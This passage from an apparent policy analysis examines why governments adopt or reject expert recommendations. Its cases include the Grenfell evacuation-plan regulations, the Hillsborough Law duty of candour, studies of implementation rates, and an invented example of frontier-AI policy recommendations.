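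*Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House* (Norman, 2026) reports that banks had called for an overhaul. The government argues that a more flexible regime would release money for British businesses, and *U.K. seeks to unlock $108B investment by relaxing banking ring-fencing rules* (Prickett, 2026) puts the sum at $108 billion. The prudential argument for relaxing the rules is that regulators have gained better ways to wind up a failing bank since 2013, so the ring-fence is less necessary. But nobody has yet tested those methods on one of the largest British banks in a general crisis.

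The Bank of England is loosening the capital rules too. In November it announced a cut in capital requirements for the largest UK-focused lenders. The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders* reports that its wider review also proposed reducing leverage requirements by 0.2%. The Bank estimates that the changes together would release about £175 billion of lending capacity, though banks need not lend it. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*, its policy committee weighed the effect of capital on borrowing costs against the cost of future crises, and wanted to correct unintended consequences of the leverage rules.

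Each change has a reason, and none abolishes the ring-fence. But Vickers and the parliamentary committee intended the ring-fence and the leverage ratio to support each other, and the authorities are now easing both at once.

### The evacuation plans that ministers accepted, then refused

A fire at Grenfell Tower in west London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. The tower had a "stay put" policy, under which residents wait in their flats because the building should contain a fire where it starts. But the fire spread through the outer cladding, and once the policy failed, people who could not manage the stairs had little chance of escape.

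In *Residential PEEPs*, an investigation for the trade magazine Inside Housing, Apps counts 21 victims with clear disabilities or other vulnerabilities. Eighteen of them had told the tower's managers about their condition. On the night of the fire, the managers' spreadsheet of vulnerable residents described only three of them as vulnerable.

The Grenfell Tower inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its first report in October 2019. It recommended that the law require the owner and manager of every high-rise residential building to prepare a personal emergency evacuation plan (PEEP) for each resident who might be unable to escape alone. Such plans are common in workplaces, but guidance from the Local Government Association had called them "usually unrealistic" in blocks of flats.

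The Conservative government first accepted the recommendation, but the Home Office then proposed to apply it only to some buildings. After a bereaved family began a legal challenge, the Home Office agreed to consult again in 2021. In May 2022 it refused to require the plans. According to Apps, industry experts had advised that the idea was "completely impracticable and not doable".

Its published objections concerned practicality, proportionality and safety. Most blocks have no staff at night, so nobody would be there to carry a resident downstairs before the fire service arrived. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, and carrying someone safely usually takes at least two people. Residents would probably pay for the staff through their service charges. Officials also feared that a slow evacuation down a single staircase could block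 other residents and firefighters.

These are serious objections to staffing every tower, but the inquiry had asked for plans, not staff. A deaf resident might need only a vibrating alarm, and someone who walks slowly might need only a handrail and advice to leave early. Some residents would have no workable plan without helpers, but that would be a reason to limit what landlords must provide for them, not to refuse plans for everyone.

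Ministers offered a narrower scheme for buildings with known fire safety problems. Claddag, a campaign group founded by disabled leaseholders, challenged the refusal by judicial review, and the High Court heard the case in December 2022. In a judicial review, a judge decides whether ministers acted lawfully and can order them to reconsider, but cannot write the fire regulations for them. Compulsory plans came back only through a political decision, after Labour won the 2024 election.

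The existing fire safety law already let ministers make regulations of this kind, and they had used it in 2022 for other recommendations by the same inquiry. A shortage of parliamentary time therefore does not explain the delay.

### What the 2026 regulations require

The new regulations took effect in England on 6 April 2026, almost six and a half years after the recommendation.

| | Inquiry's recommendation, 2019 | Regulations, 2026 |
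|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Every high-rise residential building | Those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, and those over 11 metres that residents must evacuate all at once |
| Residents | All whose ability to escape alone may be compromised | Those who would have difficulty and who agree to take part |
| Main duty | Prepare a personal evacuation plan | Offer an assessment, consider safety measures and agree a written statement of what to do in a fire |
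| Equipment and changes | Not specified | Whatever is "reasonable and proportionate" |
| Staff to help people out | Not specified | None required |

Laura Vicinanza of the disability charity Inclusion London thinks disabled people are no safer than in 2017. In *Nine years after Grenfell, are disabled people any safer?* (2026), Vicinanza objects that the rules leave out lower buildings, where fires also happen. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but ministers did not weaken the inquiry's advice on this point, because the inquiry had also limited its recommendation to high-rise blocks. Vicinanza's other complaints are about changes ministers did make to the advice. Landlords can refuse an evacuation chair as too expensive, they need consent several times before they prepare a plan, and the rules do not make them ask for it in an accessible way or a minimum number of times.

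Jenni Seex, head of fire protection at Greater Manchester's fire service, told a housing conference in June that the regulations were better than nothing. But she asked landlords not to call the documents PEEPs, because residents would expect a full plan and feel let down, according to Inside Housing's *Residential PEEPs ‘trying to solve a problem that shouldn’t exist’* (2026). Fire services enforce the regulations as a whole but not individual assessments or statements, and nobody is responsible for settling disputes over who should pay. The article says landlords must pay for equipment, while Vicinanza says residents may have to do without it if they cannot afford it. The "reasonable and proportionate" test helps explain how both can describe the same rules.

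Seex also made the more basic objection that residents whose flats are safe from a fire elsewhere in the building should not need to leave, so landlords might do more good by spending money on sprinklers and repairs. But repairs take years, and disabled residents live in the defective buildings in the meantime.

The cost argument still affects policy. Housing LIN's *Residential Personal Emergency Evacuation Plans and fire safety* (2026) lists a November presentation by housing ministry officials on the requirements and on a grant for social housing providers. Inside Housing's *Two evacuation lifts to be required in high rises* reports that the Building Safety Regulator has proposed at least two evacuation lifts in every new block over 18 metres, which would let people who cannot use stairs leave by themselves. The change would start in three years and would not help people in existing towers.

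Anyone can compare the recommendation, the refusal and the regulations. The published reasons do not show how much weight each reason had, so any explanation of why ministers accepted the advice and later rejected it is partly inference.

### Where the duty of candour came from

Ninety-seven Liverpool supporters died after a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in April 1989. An independent panel confirmed in 2012 that police had hidden their own mistakes and blamed the supporters, and in 2016 an inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The government then asked James Jones, the bishop who had chaired the panel, to report on the families' experiences.

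Jones's 2017 report had 25 "points of learning" and proposed a duty of candour for police officers. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* traces a duty of candour on all public authorities to this report. But that wider duty came from two lawyers for the families, Pete Weatherby and Elkan Abrahamson, according to Westminster Brief's *Duty of Candour for Public Authorities and Legal Representation for Bereaved Families*, a copy of a Commons debate. The lawyers were advocates for one side, not an independent expert body. Andy Burnham, then a Labour MP, introduced their bill in 2017, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for that year's election.

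Conservative ministers did not reply to the bishop until December 2023. They signed a charter of principles for dealing with bereaved families but declined to create a general duty of candour, saying that newer laws and codes already covered most officials. Somers-Joce (2025), in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?*, agrees that much disclosure law already exists but calls it piecemeal. Under freedom of information law, for example, an authority usually has to release information when somebody asks for it, while a duty of candour would require it to disclose information without being asked.

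Labour promised the law in its 2024 manifesto, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer set a deadline of 15 April 2025, the disaster's 36th anniversary.

### The draft that nobody published

The deadline passed because of a dispute over a draft. In March 2025, officials showed it to Burnham, by then mayor of Greater Manchester, to the mayor of the Liverpool City Region and to one of the campaign's lawyers. Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who led the campaign in Parliament, said that it contained nothing on funding lawyers for families and only an "aspirational objective" in place of the duty, according to Vibe 107.6's *Starmer warned over fears of ‘toothless’ Hillsborough Law replacement*. Officials could have ignored such an objective without breaking the law.

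The Independent (2025) reported claims that officials were trying to weaken the bill, and that the concern was over whom the duty would cover. The government did not publish the draft, so Byrne's account is the main evidence, and no document shows who wrote the weaker wording or why. Judging by the safeguards in the later bill, officials may have worried about legal certainty, since a broad duty with criminal penalties could expose a junior clerk to prosecution for misjudging what was relevant. This is a guess, and the government did not give that reason for the March draft.

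Byrne kept pressing ministers by introducing a rival bill in July, as Dunton (2025) reported in *MP tables ‘real’ Hillsborough Law with duty of candour for civil servants*. Ministers said they were listening to the families and redrafting. On 16 September they introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which contained both provisions Byrne had found missing.

UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* lists the papers that explain the bill as ministers introduced it, including explanatory notes, a human rights memorandum and an assessment of the duty's impact. The list omits the earlier draft and the instructions behind that draft, so outsiders can trace changes after September 2025 but have to rely on participants' accounts for anything earlier.

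### What the bill requires

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty in two stages. An authority or official who has reason to think they hold relevant information must first tell the inquiry or inquest. They must then give all the help they reasonably can when the person in charge directs them to, including correcting errors in their earlier statements.

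Suppose a patient dies after an ambulance arrives an hour late, and the ambulance service's records show that a dispatcher sent the ambulance to the wrong address. The service would have to tell the coroner, without being asked, that it had relevant records. Once the coroner gave a direction, it would have to hand them over, point out the important entry and state its position. Its chief executive would have to take all reasonable steps to ensure this.

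Breaking the duty could bring up to two years in prison, but only for someone who meant to impede the investigation or, at the second stage, was reckless about impeding it. The person leading a very large inquiry, such as the one on Covid-19, could tell most officials not to notify it, which would prevent thousands of unnecessary letters.

The duty applies to some private companies. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a firm that supplies a public authority with faulty software that harms the public. This happened in the Post Office scandal, in which the authorities prosecuted branch managers over losses that a computer system had falsely reported. The duty could also apply to a company that supplied a public authority with an AI system that harmed the public.

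A separate offence covers officials who mislead the public. The dishonesty must be serious or repeated and relate to a matter of significant public concern. The conduct must also cause or potentially cause harm, depart markedly from proper behaviour, and be something a reasonable person would consider seriously improper. Ministers wanted to catch a police force that knowingly publishes a false account of a disaster without punishing clumsy answers in interviews. These conditions make the law clearer for officials but also make prosecution harder.

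These duties do not cover Parliament or the courts. In February 2026 Jenny Jones, a Green peer, asked why MPs and peers should be exempt from the offence of misleading the public (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026)). The ministry justifies a related exclusion, from the duty to adopt a code of ethics, by citing judicial independence and Parliament's right to regulate itself. The principle is old, but here it also exempts the people who are passing the law. The campaigning charity Public Law Project, in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), wanted the duty to apply more widely in ombudsman cases. The bill lets ministers add other kinds of investigation later.

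The bill also adopts the Law Commission's 2020 recommendation to replace the old common-law offence of misconduct in public office with two clearer ones. The government had not legislated on that recommendation for almost five years, until it included the change in this bill, which had much stronger public support.

### The security services

The longest dispute in the Commons was over how the duty would apply to intelligence officers. Early in 2026 the government proposed an amendment that would have covered individual officers, but only with the approval of the head of their service. Briefly's *Government pulls amendment to Hillsborough law after backlash* quotes the campaigners' objection that the people running a service could then decide whether to disclose information about it.

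Officials needed someone with the full picture to check information before it was disclosed, because an officer may not know that an apparently harmless detail could identify a source or reveal how a service intercepts messages. But the families had reason to distrust the heads of the services. In 2023 the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that MI5's official account did not accurately reflect what its officers had thought at the time.

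The government withdrew the amendment. The BBC's *Government pulls Hillsborough Law amendment after backlash* reported that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence services, had not supported it, and that the head of MI5 had spoken to some MPs himself as ministers worried about a rebellion. Unlike the amendment, those conversations are not on the public record, so outsiders cannot tell what MI5 asked for.

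The compromise, in clause 6 of the bill, keeps the head of the service in the chain but replaces the head's choice with a duty. It also applies to defence intelligence, the National Crime Agency and counter-terrorism police. An officer with sensitive information gives it to the head of the service, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head can hold it back in two situations:

- Somebody has applied under existing law to restrict its disclosure. The inquiry must still receive as much as it needs to decide the application.
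- Somebody has asked a minister to turn the inquiry into a statutory one, which has formal powers to handle secret evidence.

The families won the main point, but the second exception leaves ministers some influence, because they can have a non-statutory inquiry suspended if a statutory one is likely to investigate the matter adequately. An inquiry would also still depend on the head to pass on everything that officers handed in, although the head could be prosecuted for hiding it.

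MPs unanimously backed the bill on 14 July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs* (2026). Burnham, who had introduced the first version nine years earlier, spoke in the debate and became prime minister later that month.

### The bill in late 2026

The Lords gave the bill its second reading on 1 September, and it went into committee. The listed speakers for that debate included Eliza Manningham-Buller, a former head of MI5, and Brenda Hale, a former president of the Supreme Court (UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026). Peers can still propose changes to clause 6. The law firm Weightmans expected Royal Assent in late 2026 or early 2027 (Weightmans' *Hillsborough Law*).

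Once in force, the duty of candour would also apply to inquiries already under way. The government is considering giving public authorities six months after Royal Assent to adopt their codes of ethics, and has asked them what might make that impossible.

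## How often commission recommendations become law

Terrorist attacks, bank failures and fatal fires get far more attention than most subjects of official inquiries, so those cases don't show how often governments usually act on expert advice. Several researchers and public bodies have tried to measure this across a wider range of cases. Their headline figures run from about a fifth to about two-thirds, partly because they counted different things.

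### What the studies found

The Law Commission of England and Wales, one of the two bodies behind the self-driving vehicle scheme, has kept the longest record. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 262 law reform reports between 1965 and 31 March 2026. Governments have implemented 171 of them (65%) "in whole or in part" and rejected 31 (12%). Most of the others are waiting for a decision or for legislation, but governments accepted six that will not be implemented.

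The 65% figure overstates how often recommendations become law, because it includes reports that the government has accepted but is still working on, and reports of which only a small part became law. The Commission's 2016 report on customers who lose prepayments when a shop fails is among the year's successes because the government acted on one recommendation, about Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes. The political parties also seldom disagree about many of the Commission's subjects, such as wills, trusts and arbitration, so a panel that recommends legal duties for AI companies should expect more opposition.

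Public inquiries have been less successful. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined ten of the 26 inquiries that had started and finished since 2005 in its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018). Eight of the ten made 620 recommendations in total. The auditors estimated that the government had accepted 45% outright and another 33% in principle, in part or subject to wider reform, had rejected 7%, and had given no clear response to 15%.

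Two inquiries strongly affect those percentages. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry into hospital care made 290 of the recommendations, and the government accepted 201 of them. Of the other 330, it accepted 80, or 24%. The Leveson inquiry into the press made 92 recommendations, which account for almost all of the 15% that received no clear response. The auditors measured only the government's replies, because no organisation in government or Parliament had the job of tracking what happened afterwards.

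The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* that only six of 68 inquiries since 1990 had received dedicated follow-up from a select committee. Its programme director, Emma Norris, called implementation "patchy" when the Institute published the full study in 2017. She later told a House of Lords committee that monitoring was "ad hoc", but that inquiries do lead to change, such as stricter criminal record checks, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The Institute has since counted 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, or about 59 per inquiry, according to the Solicitors Journal. That count doesn't show how many recommendations governments followed.

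The most detailed American research is by the political scientist Jordan Tama, whose *Terrorism and National Security Reform* examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama recorded whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also used interviews with 209 commissioners, staff and officials to score each commission's impact from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission had the highest, 4.61, according to a set of reviews by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*.

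Dahl, a reviewer, pointed out that Tama's standard for success was low, since a commission could meet it even if the new policy achieved nothing. This helps explain why Amy Zegart, who studied 12 commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the 2001 attacks, reached a much gloomier conclusion. Many of the people Tama interviewed were also rating their own work. Tama released a later version of the data, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), so other researchers can check the analysis.

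### Why the rates are not comparable

| Advice | Unit counted | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission reports since 1965 | Reports | Implemented wholly or partly, including unfinished work | 65% |
| Eight British inquiries | Recommendations | Accepted outright | 45% |
| 99 US commissions, in an earlier study by Thomas Wolanin | Commissions | The president or Congress acted on an important recommendation | About half |
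| A US House committee on modernising Congress | Recommendations | Fully implemented | 21% |

The last row comes from Roll Call's *Modernization Committee tracks its own progress as clock keeps ticking* (2021). The committee tracked its own 97 recommendations and announced that more than 60% had made progress, but only 20 were complete. Both figures were accurate, but they give very different impressions when reported separately.

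People can also count the same government reply differently. When the government answered the Lords committee on inquiries in February 2025, the committee's chairman, Lord Norton, said the government had agreed with "all our principal recommendations" (UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025)). The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) counted six of the nine recommendations as accepted.

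An invented case shows how far the method matters. Suppose that an expert body makes ten recommendations on frontier AI, and that this is the position three years after the government replied:

| Recommendation | Government's reply | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Yearly outside audits of large developers | Accepted in principle | Developers may hire an auditor if they wish |
| 2. Power to stop a dangerous release | Rejected | Nothing |
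| 3. Compulsory incident reports | Accepted | Enacted, but not in force |
| 4. Whistleblower protection | Accepted | In force for employees, not contractors |
| 5. Published safety frameworks | Accepted | In force |
| 6. Yearly official report on AI risks | Accepted | Done |
| 7. An advisory committee | Accepted | Done |
| 8. An official glossary | Accepted | Done |
| 9. Training for civil servants | Accepted in principle | Course in preparation |
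| 10. One website for test results | Accepted | Done |

The government accepted seven recommendations outright and two more "in principle", so it can say it accepted nine. Eight are at least partly implemented, counting unfinished work, but only five are complete and in effect. The Law Commission's method would give a rate of 100%, because there is only one report and the government has implemented part of it. If the audit was the main recommendation, a study of main recommendations only would record a failure, unless it counted permission to hire an auditor as partial adoption.

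Weighting the recommendations changes the result again. If the first three are worth 20 points each, the next two 10 each and the last five 4 each, the five completed items earn 26 of 100 points. A minister would choose different weights from a campaigner, but leaving the items unweighted is also a choice, because it treats the glossary as equal to the power to stop a release.

### Why recommendations are lost

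The best statistical evidence comes from Tama, who found that commissions had more influence when a disaster or scandal had prompted them, when the president or an agency had set them up rather than Congress, and when their task was narrow. Tama argues that a crisis briefly makes existing arrangements unpopular, and a quick, focused commission can report before that changes. This suggests that British inquiries are at a disadvantage, since they took 40 months on average by the National Audit Office's count. One exception to the pattern is the 9/11 Commission, which scored highest of all for influence even though Congress created it and gave it a broad task.

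In January 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil, and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the commission's main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security followed in November 2002 (Tama, 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). This is good evidence that a rejected idea can survive, but it took a catastrophe to revive this one.

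The evidence that departments protect themselves comes mostly from interviews and individual cases. In 2005 a commission on intelligence about Iraqi weapons proposed moving the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into a new service whose budget the Director of National Intelligence would oversee. The FBI's director objected, and President Bush overruled him. Administration officials, including one at the FBI, told Tama that the change would not have happened without the commission. Their account is fairly convincing because they were admitting to their own side's resistance. The case also shows that a president can overcome such resistance.

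Elections can delay recommendations. The Arbitration Bill and the Criminal Justice Bill, which both carried Law Commission recommendations, fell when the prime minister called the 2024 election, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*. The new government brought the Arbitration Bill back in July, and it became law in February 2025. A change of government can either advance recommendations or set them back. Labour introduced the evacuation plans that Conservative ministers had refused, while the Trump administration's cuts helped to reduce the number of Solarium recommendations counted as implemented.

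Governments cite cost more readily than any other reason for rejecting recommendations, as they did over evacuation plans. This makes cost easy to document, but its real influence is hard to assess because a minister who dislikes a proposal for other reasons can call it expensive. Neither the National Audit Office nor the Law Commission sorted recommendations by cost, so their figures cannot show whether expensive recommendations fail more often. The National Audit Office also found that public responses did not often explain why the government had accepted or rejected a particular recommendation, so much of the evidence about motives comes from the minority of cases in which someone gave a reason.

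The influence of lobbying is hard to measure. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, while "regulatory capture" means that an industry has succeeded in turning a law or regulator to its own advantage at the public's expense. The most precise evidence in AI policy comes from California, where five of the thirteen cuts to SB 53 largely matched requests in the trade associations' letters, four matched in part and four matched nothing in them. In Europe, developers had private workshops with the people drafting the Code of Practice, but the final text kept external evaluation.

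These cases are strong evidence that companies ask for narrower laws and often get them. They do not show that the requests caused the narrowing, and they fall well short of proving capture, which would also require evidence that the public lost by the change. Measuring what happens after a report appears can also miss influence on the experts who wrote it. Some members of the US commission on AI worked for companies that stood to gain from the public spending it recommended. If Congress adopts such a recommendation, a count of implemented recommendations includes it as a success, whether or not company interests shaped it.

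### Deadlines and draft clauses

The simplest remedy is to require a reply to recommendations. In 2014 a House of Lords committee asked the British government for a law requiring public bodies to answer an inquiry's recommendations, with replies published within three months. The government refused to legislate and thought six months was more achievable. The National Audit Office found that the government then published a detailed response within six months for only two of the next eight inquiries.

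Since an Act of 2009, the Lord Chancellor has had a legal duty to tell Parliament every year which Law Commission proposals the government has implemented and which it has decided not to, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission proposals* (2013). That report, for the year to January 2013, was the third. The one for the year to January 2026 should have been the sixteenth, but the Ministry's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission proposals* for that year was only the tenth. A single report covered 2018 to 2023. A legal duty does not guarantee punctual reports if ministers face no consequences for being late. The Commission's 65% figure covers the period since 1965, so it cannot show whether the duty has led to more legislation.

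Recommendations that come with draft clauses have a better record of becoming law. The Law Commission usually attaches a draft bill to its final report, and since 2009 twelve of its bills have become law through a special parliamentary procedure. One of them, on digital assets such as crypto-tokens, received Royal Assent in December 2025, about a year after the Commission published its draft legislation. But the procedure is only for uncontroversial bills, which generally means that the front benches of all the main parties support them in principle, so these bills might have passed anyway, if more slowly.

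A good draft bill cannot make a government willing to act. When the Commission published a complete draft Wills Act in May 2025, the government welcomed the report the same day but promised only further announcements. Brazil's complete clauses have not become law either, while the report on self-driving vehicles had no draft bill but led to an Act. Drafts probably help most where ministers agree with the policy but lack the time or staff to turn it into a bill.

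### Scrutiny, trackers and permanent bodies

Pre-legislative scrutiny means legislators examine a draft bill before a minister introduces it. The evidence for it here is one case, in which a committee strengthened the draft banking bill. That committee had an unusually independent chairman, so another might achieve less. Scrutiny also comes too late for anything officials left out of the draft, unless the committee knows to ask for it, and it cannot happen if the government publishes no draft.

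Public trackers are useful for showing when recommendations fail, but they do not prevent failure. The House committee in Washington tracked its recommendations because it did not want them "collecting dust on a shelf". The Solarium project counted implemented recommendations every year, but the number still fell in 2025.

Close follow-up seems to have helped after the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. Health ministers met weekly to go through the report, and the inquiry's chairman stayed in touch with them, according to the National Audit Office. According to the Institute for Government, the Commons health committee investigated the response, and the department produced an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later. No other inquiry in the auditors' sample had nearly as many recommendations accepted. But Mid Staffordshire was also a national scandal, so ministers had strong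 reasons to act even without follow-up.

Most expert bodies close when they report. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, the most recent Lords committee to study this problem, closed on 16 September 2024, the day it published its report. It had heard from Neil Comrie, who worked on implementing the recommendations of a royal commission on bushfires in Victoria, Australia. The committee considered independent monitors like him but preferred a permanent joint committee of both Houses, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* (2025). In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, the UK government promised to examine how to make ministers more accountable for the recommendations they accept.

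American experience gives some support for keeping commissions going after they report. Tama's case studies link a commission's influence to vigorous campaigning after its report, and the 9/11 commissioners campaigned for years. Holsti and colleagues report that Harold Brown, who led a 1996 review of the intelligence agencies, admitted that his commission "didn't make a big push". The comparison is only suggestive, because it is easier to keep campaigning for proposals that the public already likes. A body that campaigns for its own advice is also a poor judge of whether the government was right to reject that advice, so ideally different people would do the campaigning and the monitoring.

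### The freedom to refuse

Any of these remedies could go too far. Voters cannot remove a panel of experts as they can a government, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* notes a concern that legislators use such panels to hand off difficult decisions. Tama replies that bipartisan commissions can serve voters better than a polarised legislature, since their proposals often appeal to the many Americans who support neither party. That is a good reason for legislators to consider commissions' advice, but it does not justify requiring them to follow it.

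A duty to reply avoids this objection, because a minister can still reject a recommendation by giving reasons. Draft clauses, trackers and permanent committees also avoid it, because they make advice politically harder to ignore but leave ministers the choice.

The United States went further with military base closures, which legislators tend to resist in their own districts. The president and Congress had to accept or reject a commission's recommendations without revising them, as Tama notes in explaining why the study left those commissions out. That rule was reasonable for a list of bases, but it would be harder to justify for an AI safety law, because legislators who could not revise the experts' text could not correct its mistakes.
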